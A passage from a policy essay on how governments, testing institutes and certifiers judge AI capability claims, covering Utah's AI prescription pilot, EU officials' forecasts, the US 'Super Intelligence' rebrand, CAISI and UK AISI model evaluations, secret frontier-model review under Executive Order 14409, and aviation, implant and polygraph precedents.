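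The memorandum also argues that critics hold the AI to a higher standard than people. The critics wanted it to have access to each patient's full health record, but pharmacists in most states can already give short emergency refills based on past prescriptions, and telehealth doctors often renew medicines for patients they have never met. The memorandum also notes differences that weaken this comparison. A pharmacist talks to the patient face to face, and an emergency doctor can examine them. The pilot is for long-term illness, where missing records matter most.

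The figure of 125,000 deaths overstates what faster renewals could achieve, because people also stop taking medicines due to cost, side effects or forgetfulness, and quick renewals do little about those. But the underlying argument is sound, and it would apply equally if the FDA kept a working stroke detector off the market until a trial was finished.

Whether early permission saves lives overall depends on rates that nobody has measured. Suppose the AI handles 100,000 renewals, 5,000 of those patients would otherwise have run out of medicine, and one in 500 of those gaps would have caused serious harm. The AI then prevents ten serious harms. It does more harm than good if it causes more than ten serious harms that a doctor would have avoided, or more than one per 10,000 renewals. To rule out a rate that high, doctors would have to review about 30,000 renewals without finding a serious error.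 Doctronic's first two stages cover 1,250 patients. If doctors reviewed 5–10% of renewals after that, they would reach 30,000 only once the AI had issued roughly 300,000 to 600,000.

Besides the sample, there are other safeguards. Pharmacists can question a renewal, and the company must report complaints and any harm it learns of. The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that the incidents reported early in the pilot were rated between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". These ratings are mildly reassuring, although doctors were still catching errors before they reached anyone.

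Early permission is easier to defend when monitoring can detect the harms that matter and permission ends if the evidence doesn't arrive. Lee and colleagues suggest making FDA clearances lapse if the company doesn't supply confirming data. The FDA monitors devices after clearance through manufacturers' reports and a database of adverse events. But of the 182 recalls that Lee and colleagues studied, 108 were still unresolved when the study ended, including 20 that had been open for more than three years.

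Utah's pilots expire, but the state is already drafting permanent rules. On 24 November 2026 it published a draft law for the 2027 session covering AI systems that diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review by a clinician, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). The draft would hold the company responsible as a healthcare provider and would not shield it from malpractice claims. The acne pilot runs until 5 October 2027, so legislators may vote on the permanent rules before they have its results.

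## Official statements about how capable AI is

The FDA and Utah made decisions about particular products and required companies to submit evidence first. Political leaders can make claims about AI as a whole without meeting any such requirement. Their statements don't permit anyone to sell anything, but they can influence budgets, laws and public expectations. Outsiders often struggle to find out what evidence the statements are based on.

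### Ursula von der Leyen's forecast

In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told a conference on the EU budget that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said. She was arguing that the budget should be more flexible because nobody could predict where innovation would lead during its next seven-year period.

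The Commission later disclosed that it had based the forecast on statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, whose companies all profit when people expect a great deal of AI. RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reported that 73 scientists responded with a letter asking von der Leyen to retract the statement and seek impartial evidence. The letter had more than 200 signatures by 17 November, according to *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, written by two of the letter's supporters (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025). The letter described the executives' claims as "manifestly bound with their financial imperatives and not rigorous science".

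A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was saying only that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested", not predicting human-level AI for the next year. That was a much safer claim, and there was good evidence for it. But von der Leyen had given a date, which the spokesperson neither defended nor withdrew.

Von der Leyen's comparison between 2050 and "next year" also made the change in expert opinion look larger than it was. The older date is close to the middle estimate in surveys of AI researchers. In a survey of 2,778 researchers in late 2023, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 10% chance by 2027. AI should approach human reasoning before it outperforms people at everything, but von der Leyen was still comparing a middle estimate from one group with an early estimate from another. Amodei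 had written in October 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer, and von der Leyen left out the second possibility.

Better evidence was available from METR, which in March 2025 measured AI systems by how long the tasks they could complete take a skilled person. The best model succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about an hour, and that length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. If the trend continued, the length would reach about nine hours by the end of 2026. Most of METR's tasks involved software, and trends can stop, so these results could not establish that AI would approach human reasoning in general. They would have supported a statement that AI might soon do a day's work in some fields and that the EU should plan for the possibility.

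In May 2025, then, the Commission had reason to take the forecast seriously but not to present it as what "we expect".

### How the forecast has fared

The forecast has done much better than its critics expected, and in mathematics AI has gone well past approaching human reasoning. AI systems have proved many long-open results in 2026, including, in November, the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

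AI performs less consistently on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question, their average fell to 86%. A person who could prove a famous theorem would rarely change their answer to an easy question because someone reworded it.

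This result is only partly evidence against von der Leyen. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so it concentrates on weaknesses. Errors in visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and a model that misreads a picture may still reason correctly from that misreading. If "human reasoning" means solving hard problems about as well as capable people do, the forecast was right. If it means being as dependable as a person on everyday questions, AI has come close but is not there yet. Von der Leyen never said which she meant, so both she and her critics can find some support in the record.

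The outcome is also a reason not to dismiss the executives' predictions because of their financial interests. People who run AI companies see unreleased models and know how much computing power they are about to buy, so their forecasts can be informative. But officials can't easily tell which forecasts are. In 2016 Elon Musk predicted that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017, and it did not. An authority that repeats executives' predictions without asking for the evidence will pass on wrong ones along with informative ones.

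Shrishak and Birhane worry most about how such statements affect policy and spending. They point to the Commission's plan for an "AI Continent", which anticipates a leap towards artificial general intelligence, and to a policy of considering AI as a potential solution in organisations' strategic decisions. They also cite public spending, including about €7 million over three years for the Commission's own generative-AI project and nearly €200 million in payments to Amazon and Microsoft for cloud services. But the cloud payments date from 2020 to 2024, before the speech, and would presumably have been made for ordinary computing anyway. The AI Continent plan is better evidence that optimistic forecasts had entered policy, although it doesn't show that the Commission would have spent less without them. Von der Leyen's proposal for a budget that can change as technology does made sense whether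 or not the forecast was right.

### A figure from a withdrawn study

On 25 September 2025 Ekaterina Zaharieva, the EU's research commissioner, said that "in materials science, AI could drive patent filings up by almost 40%". Science|Business, a research-policy news service, traced the figure to its probable source, a study that a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had posted online in 2024. The study, which had already been discredited when Zaharieva spoke, reported that scientists at a company filed 39% more patents after they began to use AI.

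MIT had disowned the study in May 2025, four months before the speech, saying it had no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research. The Commission did not deny that the study was the source of the figure. A spokesperson said other studies, including a recent article in *Nature*, pointed to an effect of similar size, but the *Nature* article did not mention AI's effect on patents. None of the materials scientists whom Science|Business contacted could suggest another source.

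Even a sound study of one company could not have supported a forecast for a whole field, because companies differ in how readily they patent, and a firm that adopts a tool early may be unusually well suited to it. Zaharieva could easily have defended a more modest version of the claim. Several of the scientists thought AI was helping their field, and one said machine learning had been speeding it up for 20 years.

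Her mistake is easier to judge than von der Leyen's. Experts could reasonably disagree about how soon AI would approach human reasoning, but a quick search in September 2025 would have shown that MIT had rejected this study. The figure was still on the Commission's website when Science|Business published its report. Someone should have checked it, given that nearly €100 million was set aside for AI in science in 2026 and 2027.

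### Calling AI "super intelligence"

The American order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" in letters, reports, websites and press statements. Unlike von der Leyen's forecast, which gave a date, the order makes its claim about AI's capability through this change of name.

The order defines super intelligence the same way federal law already defines artificial intelligence. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes that definition as any machine-based system that can, for objectives people set, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The official term therefore covers systems as simple as a spam filter.

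Croxton (2026) noted in *'Super Intelligence'* that the phrase was already a term of art before Trump adopted it. Most people who work on AI use it for something much grander than Trump does, usually a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field.

The order gives capability as its reason for the new term, which it says "more appropriately captures the promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*). It also asserts that today's frontier systems do much more than imitate or automate parts of human intelligence. Trump, who had complained about the word "artificial" since July 2025, told the United Nations that the new term was "much more accurate".

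According to Hendrix, Trump had also opened a poll on Truth Social on 19 September, with "superior", "extreme" and "supreme" intelligence among the options. But Stanciuc describes a choice between two names: "super intelligence", which got 65% of more than 50,000 votes, and "superior intelligence", which got the rest. She found no other consultation cited in the order. The poll can show which name Trump's followers like, but it isn't evidence about what AI can do.

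The science adviser's draft of a new legal definition was due on 28 November, according to *The government stops saying AI* (2026) by Inside the Suits, a site that tracks such promises. The draft goes to the president, so the public may not see it immediately. On 6 December, Giella was still giving the new term the old statutory definition.

#### Can a name be a capability claim?

If the order defines SI as AI, one could argue that calling a program SI claims no more about it than calling it AI did. Names also lose their literal meaning with use, which is why people don't expect a smartphone to be smart. Similarly, John McCarthy used "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop, when no machine had much intelligence. Litt (2026) argues in *Why Trump’s Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters* that the way we talk about AI already puts too much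 emphasis on intelligence and too little on artifice.

That argument is weaker because the government chose a name with an established meaning and said that it describes the technology better. Readers who know that meaning, or who just know what "super" means, will take the name as a description. It might raise their estimates of what the technology can do, as the single word "breakthrough" raised people's estimates of a drug's effectiveness in the experiment. Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on "super intelligence", so the size of the effect is unknown.

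The name fit some AI systems but not most. By September 2026 there was strong evidence that the best models could surpass experts at some tasks, particularly in mathematics, but no such evidence for the thousands of ordinary programs that the order also covers. The government could have made an accurate claim by reserving the name for the systems it accurately described. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, proposes roughly that. He says Congress will use the term only for a frontier model that has reached, or is close to, "the high bar of super intelligence".

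The distinction could matter in procurement. The immigration agency ICE has asked companies to build "SI-powered" surveillance for detention facilities, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (2026). Ordinary image-recognition software could meet that description under the order's definition, so an official who later read the contract might think the agency had bought something much more capable.

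The term "super intelligence" could also mislead investors. In late November Trump said that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would soon make it mandatory (Tangermann, 2026, *Trump Furious That Nobody Is Calling AI by His Dingbat New Name*). In 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers for exaggerating their use of AI. If it now required companies to call their products super intelligence, it would be requiring the kind of exaggeration it fined those advisers for.

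The change also leaves lawmakers without a distinct word for systems far beyond today's. Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to ban such systems, which he calls superintelligence, but under the order's definition that word covers software that agencies have used for years. The law firm Wiley says in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that complications may arise if federal terms differ from those in state laws, industry standards and companies' compliance programmes.

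#### Who uses the name

Agencies have adopted the term "Super Intelligence" widely but unevenly. On 2 October the government's AI.gov site used "AI" 45 times and never used "Super Intelligence". By 29 October the site had become SI.gov and no longer used "AI", according to Inside the Suits. Other agencies mix the terms. The State Department describes its Pax Silica initiative as an effort on "Super Intelligence" but uses "AI" four times further down the page. Half of the 12 research projects in an Energy Department announcement have "AI" in their names. Some of this inconsistency is due to delay, because the order sets no date for the switch and doesn't require agencies to change older documents.

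The new name has had less success outside the federal government. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". In the third-quarter earnings calls that CNBC analysed, only Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta used the new name consistently, while executives at Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet said "AI".

Trump has called people who keep the old term "the enemy", and MIT Technology Review worries that using "super intelligence" could become a test of political loyalty. That would make the term even less informative about technology, because a listener can't tell whether an agency or company using it is describing a powerful system or trying to stay on good terms with the president.

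### American evaluations of Chinese models

The American testing centre, then called CAISI, had a much better basis for its claims about capability because it measured the models. At the end of September 2025 it published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and others were private tests that CAISI had built with universities and federal agencies.

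CAISI found that the best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI also found that one American model matched the performance of DeepSeek's best at 35% lower cost on average.

The differences in security were larger. When testers used a common method of bypassing a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also, on average, 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions designed to divert them from the user's task. In a separate test, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

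Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the report made clear that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His claims went further than the test scores supported. CAISI had tested models from only one Chinese company, DeepSeek, which had released a newer experimental model the day before the report came out. A buyer might also reasonably choose a somewhat weaker model that it can download, modify and run on its own computers.

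Critics objected that the choice of tests favoured American models. Eric Hartford, who develops open-weight models (ones whose files anyone can download), accused the government of turning open science into a security scare. The political test is the clearest example of a one-sided choice. It looked for misleading claims that serve the Chinese government but not for ones that serve the American government, so an American model could hardly have come out worse. In the security tests, a comparison between open and closed models can partly reflect how companies release their models rather than which country they come from. A company that runs its model on its own servers can add filters around it, while anyone who downloads an open model, including an American one, can remove its safeguards.

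CAISI can reply that its main results don't depend on the political test, and that software engineering and cybersecurity are obvious things for a government to measure. Several of its benchmarks were public, and developers, including DeepSeek, already used them to advertise their models. Anyone with enough computing power can also download DeepSeek's models and repeat those tests. This is a good answer on general capability but a weaker one on security, where the headline figures depend on which attacks the testers tried.

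The choice of tests mattered again in May 2026, when CAISI evaluated a later model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model it had tested and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own published scores put it close to American models that were only a few months old. Both could be accurate reports of different tests. For example, a model that is two months behind in mathematics and fourteen months behind in cybersecurity is eight months behind on average if the two fields count equally, but five if mathematics counts three times as much.

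CAISI had good reason to use unpublished questions in some of its tests. Developers may train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes it look more capable than it is. But outsiders can't check whether private questions are fair. CAISI could reduce this problem by announcing its tests and their weights before it sees any results, reporting a separate lag for each field, and releasing the questions once it has finished with them.

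In its evaluation of V4, CAISI also found that DeepSeek's model was cheaper to use than a small American model of similar ability on most of the benchmarks where the agency compared costs. An agency that only wanted to promote American products would probably have left that out. There is therefore stronger evidence of bias in Lutnick's description of the first evaluation than in the measurements.

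### The British test of Claude Mythos

UK AISI tested Claude Mythos after Anthropic made a claim about the model that many people had reason to doubt. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release the model, then called Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected companies and organisations access so that they could repair their systems first. Some critics saw this as marketing. Calling a product too dangerous to sell also tells customers and investors how powerful it is, and outsiders without access could not test the claim.

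UK AISI had access to Mythos and published its results within about a week. It tested the model on security puzzles and simulated attacks on practice computer networks, and Mythos did clearly better than earlier models had on the same tests. It could carry out long, multi-step attacks and was the first model to complete one of the simulations, though only on some attempts.

This case was close to ideal for official testing. The claim was about a capability, which even occasional success can establish. Earlier models had taken the same tests, so UK AISI could also say how large the advance was. If Anthropic had exaggerated, the results would probably have shown it, whereas the Commission could not have detected an exaggeration by repeating what executives said.

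UK AISI noted that its practice networks had no defenders working to stop the attack, and that the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. The institute therefore said it could not tell whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems. Its test also did not confirm Anthropic's claim that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. The software's maintainers were best placed to check that claim, since they had to decide whether each reported flaw was real.

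Critics who suspected marketing may have been partly right, since a true claim can be good publicity, especially when a government confirms it. But once UK AISI had confirmed the claim, they could no longer reasonably dismiss it as only marketing. UK AISI did not call the model safe or endorse Anthropic's decision to restrict it.

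## Independence and secrecy of the bodies that judge AI

UK AISI's result on Mythos carried weight partly because the institute could have reported that Anthropic was exaggerating. The value of an official verdict therefore depends on whether the evaluator can reach unwelcome conclusions, and outsiders can be sure of that only if they can check its work.

Political or commercial pressure on a tester has the same effect as a worse test. Suppose a quarter of new models are dangerous, and an agency's tests catch 80% of those and never fail a safe one. About 6% of the models it passes are then dangerous. If the agency's superiors quietly overrule half of the failing verdicts, the share of dangerous models that pass rises from 20% to 60%, and about 17% of all passed models are dangerous. Nobody could discover this by studying the tests, because the tests haven't changed.

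### Boeing employees who checked Boeing's aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work for decades, mainly for practical reasons. In 2019 its acting head told the Senate that taking the work back would require about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion. Boeing pays the employees who check its designs on the FAA's behalf. The FAA can keep any check for itself, but on the 737 MAX it eventually delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans, which set out how Boeing would show that the aircraft met the rules.

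The MAX's engines were larger and further forward than those on earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing countered this with flight-control software called MCAS, which moved a surface on the tail to bring the nose down. The version in the first safety assessment worked only at high speed and could move that surface by at most 0.6 degrees. It switched on only when both the angle between the wing and the oncoming air was steep and the g-force was high.

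In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where the tail surface has to move further to have the same effect. Boeing raised the limit on that movement to 2.5 degrees and dropped the g-force condition, so one faulty angle sensor could now trigger the software repeatedly in ordinary flight. This happened in October 2018 and March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents describing the change to MCAS. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not. An international panel of aviation authorities had already concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate.

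In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. A House of Representatives committee found that at least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of the test, and it found no evidence that they told the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they perceived undue pressure.

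Experts appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the FAA's delegation system was effective and should be kept, with improvements. That conclusion has some merit, because Boeing's engineers know its aircraft far better than a visiting inspector could. But the FAA had to decide which checks were too important to delegate, and some of the engineers involved in that decision relied on an outdated description of MCAS.

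The FAA was also slow to act against an aircraft it had certified. After the first crash, its own analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after the second crash and later than China and the European Union.

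### The certifier that did not examine PIP's implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its application. The implants had a CE marking. PIP had hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland as its notified body, the kind of outside checker that the EU AI Act also uses for some systems.

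TÜV Rheinland examined PIP's quality-management system and the implant's design documents. It visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit, so PIP's staff had time to hide the industrial silicone. It never examined the implants themselves or PIP's business records, which could have shown that the company was buying too little approved gel for the number of implants it made. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had the implants.

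A French court convicted PIP's founder of fraud in 2013, but courts disagreed for years about the liability of the certifier, TÜV Rheinland. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. Germany's highest civil court then rejected one patient's claim. In 2020 it accepted in another case that a certifier could in principle be liable to patients, and sent that case back to a lower court. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

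PIP deceived TÜV Rheinland too, and the certificates may have been accurate about the paperwork. But a woman choosing an implant would reasonably have assumed that someone had examined one. A certifier who accepts an AI developer's documents without running the model could make the same mistake. The EU's later medical-device law requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples. The equivalent for AI would be unannounced tests of the version that customers use.

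### How Executive Order 14409 works

The American scheme for frontier models avoids both of these arrangements because the government does the testing itself, but it does so in secret. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026) gave officials 60 days from 2 June to set up a five-step process.

| Step | Who decides | What the public can see |
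|---|---|---|
| A test of a model's advanced cyber capabilities | The Treasury, the military (through the director of the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security | Nothing, because the order classifies the test |
| A threshold that makes a model a "covered frontier model" | The same departments | No published figure |
| Designation of a particular model | The NSA's director, after consulting other officials | The order requires no announcement |
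| Government access to the model for up to 30 days | The developer, which can refuse | Whatever the developer or government chooses to announce |
| Selection of "trusted partners" for early access | The government and the developer together | No published criteria |

The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, so the public may wait longer than 30 days. Designation is only a claim about a model's hacking capability, so whether a model is above or below the threshold does not show that it has failed or passed a safety test. The order also states that it authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

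Some critics think the order amounts to a licensing system. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) notes that ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which made them unavailable to the public. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. A company that saw what happened to Anthropic would have a strong reason to volunteer.

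The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government let Anthropic bring the models back after working with the company to strengthen their security. But the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. If the threshold and the test result are secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials restricted a model because it was dangerous or because they were angry with its developer. Those outsiders include Anthropic's competitors, who have to decide how to deal with the same officials.

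### The unpublished framework

An official told reporters that the voluntary framework was complete by the 1 August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that the White House would not say what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Companies that attended a White House meeting on 4 August agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

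Some of the contents leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Outsiders can test open models themselves, so the secret process applies to the models they are least able to check. Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they would release. That precaution is sensible because the FAA's trouble with MCAS began when Boeing changed the software after the first assessment.

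On 1 September, a non-profit group sued four government bodies for documents on the framework's contents, the companies taking part and its legal basis, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The White House had still not released the framework by 10 September (CBS News, 2026). The group and the government reached an agreement that month, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that by early November the administration had declined to produce key documents.

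The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. This slightly overstates the director's role, because the order has three departments develop the test and threshold together. But the director alone makes each designation, and everyone the director must consult is also a government official.

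The group would remedy this by using federally funded research centres as assessors. These are non-profit laboratories, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, that work for the government under long-term contracts. They already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The group also wants NIST to publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

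This would be an improvement and would not require the government to reveal the test. But it would protect against pressure from developers better than against pressure from the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors and already pays for much of their work. A laboratory that repeatedly contradicted the NSA might worry about its next contract, much as Boeing's delegated employees worried about displeasing their employer. Congress could reduce this risk by having the assessors report their disagreements to its intelligence committees as well.

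### What needs to be secret

The bodies that judge AI have good reasons to keep some of the material secret. A detailed account of which attacks a model can carry out might help criminals choose which model to use. Developers could also game a published test, for instance by tuning a model to score just below the threshold for a review.

These reasons apply to the questions and perhaps the exact threshold, but not obviously to the criteria for trusted partners, the names of participating companies, the number of models tested, or the rules on who can overrule the testers. Publishing those would barely help an attacker. UK AISI has also shown that an official body can describe a model's hacking ability and the limits of its own test within days.

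The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for members of Congress, identifies other gaps. Developers could decline to take part, officials could define covered models too narrowly, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. Storing sensitive details of leading models in federal systems also creates a target for hackers. Congress can't judge how serious most of these gaps are without seeing the framework.

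### CAISSI and the White House

The Commerce Department's testing centre might have filled part of the gap, since its job is to run unclassified evaluations. But by November 2026 it had only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent leader, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April. The next, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to Stanciuc's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). The head of NIST was running the centre as acting director.

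The centre had also almost stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. NIST's list of the centre's publications does include an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in mid-August, and new guidance issued under the name CAISSI. The centre is also taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks. Guidance on how to test is useful, but it doesn't show how a particular American model performed.

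Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report of a more formal plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official said the reason was problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

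Critics worry that political appointees could alter or mute findings to please the industry. The halt in publishing makes it hard to tell whether this has happened. The centre was never very far from politics, since it already belonged to a department whose secretary had announced that the centre's first DeepSeek evaluation showed American AI "dominates".

A plausible counterargument is that a small centre near the president may get more attention, and perhaps more money, than one deep inside the Commerce Department. A test of a dangerous model is useful only if somebody acts on it, and in June the government was able to restrict two models almost immediately. Even a fully independent evaluator will miss things if it has a tenth of the staff it needs.

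An agency can have influence without the White House controlling its findings. In the 1970s Congress separated the National Transportation Safety Board from the Transportation Department so that its crash investigators could criticise the department and the FAA. The board can't order the FAA to act, but it publishes its findings and recommendations, and the FAA has to respond. CAISI could similarly brief the White House while a law gave its director a fixed term and required the agency to publish results on a schedule. Officials would then find it harder to hold back an awkward report without anyone noticing.

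### Testers that need a developer's permission

Even a well-funded and politically independent institute would need access to the models. The US road-safety regulator buys its crash-test cars from dealers, so a manufacturer can't withhold a car because its last one did badly. An AI tester can buy access to a model once it is on sale, but testing it before release, or without its usual safeguards, normally requires the developer's help.

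CAISSI gets developers' help through voluntary agreements, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Anthropic and OpenAI were the first to sign, and the Congressional Research Service notes that their agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give early access to their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). UK AISI has no legal power to demand models either. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had yet to provide the early access they had promised months before.

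Even without a threat from the developer, testing staff who expect to need access to its next model may soften a sentence about the current one or agree to keep a result private. The effect would be strongest on published reports about models that outsiders can't obtain. CAISI's record fits this pattern. In NIST's list, four evaluations have descriptions that name the models tested. All of those models come from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai, and anyone can download them without asking.

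One innocent explanation is that assessing foreign models is among the centre's official tasks. The staff have also reported findings in a Chinese model's favour. In July, NIST (2026) said that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 appeared potentially more resistant to hijacking and to attempts to bypass its safeguards than other Chinese open models it had evaluated. Too few results for American models are public to tell whether the staff would be as frank about one.

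The American government could reduce developers' leverage by insisting on access to their models, and it seems to want more access. In August a senior official said the NSA wanted access to "all" AI models, according to Nextgov's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The United States has also asked to test new models before UK AISI does. It has an obvious security argument for testing American companies' models first, particularly if a leak could help an adversary.

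The order of testing can affect how much a second test adds. Axios reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner under the framework. If UK AISI had to wait the full 30 days, it might have little time left before release, or receive a model that the developer had already changed in response to the American tests. A second tester's evidence is most independent when it examines the same version without knowing the first tester's verdict. The delay would especially hurt outsiders, because UK AISI publishes results and the NSA's test is classified.

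Proposals before Congress would make testing before release compulsory for some models. With a legal right of access, testers would no longer depend on developers' goodwill. That right would also give the government more power over developers, so the law would need to specify who can overrule the testers and how a company can challenge them in court.

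## How governments corrected earlier endorsements of disputed technologies

A mistaken endorsement does less harm if the government corrects it quickly. Most endorsements of AI are too recent to show how quickly governments correct them, but four older technologies have long enough records. In three of these cases, officials kept relying on a claim for years after there was good evidence against it. In the fourth, DNA profiling, courts accepted a method before scientists agreed on how to interpret its results, and scientists then settled most of the dispute in about seven years.

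### The polygraph

A polygraph, or lie detector, records several bodily processes, such as heart rate, while an examiner asks questions. In a common version of the test, some questions are about the matter under investigation, such as whether the person has given secrets to a foreign government. Others are about faults that almost everyone has, such as whether they have ever betrayed a friend's trust. The examiner suspects a lie if the person reacts more strongly to the questions about the investigation. But no bodily reaction is unique to lying, and an honest person who fears being disbelieved may react the same way.

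American agencies have backed the polygraph for decades by using it to decide whom to hire and whom to trust with secrets. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a National Research Council panel reviewed the evidence for that use and found it "scanty and scientifically weak", although the test did better than guessing. The panel reported a median accuracy index of 0.86 across 52 sets of laboratory data. This means that a liar would get a more suspicious score than a truthful person 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

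The panel then calculated how a slightly better test, with an index of 0.90, would perform among 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. The results depend on how suspicious a score must be for a person to fail.

| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to spare innocent people |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent people who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
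| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 5% |

At the first threshold, the agency has to investigate 1,606 people to find eight spies. At the second, it investigates only 41, but most of the spies pass the test and keep their jobs. Stephen Fienberg, the statistician who chaired the panel, described the same trade-off to IT World Canada. No threshold avoids this trade-off, because spies are so rare that even with a small error rate, far more honest people fail the test than there are spies.

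#### Why the law treats private employers differently

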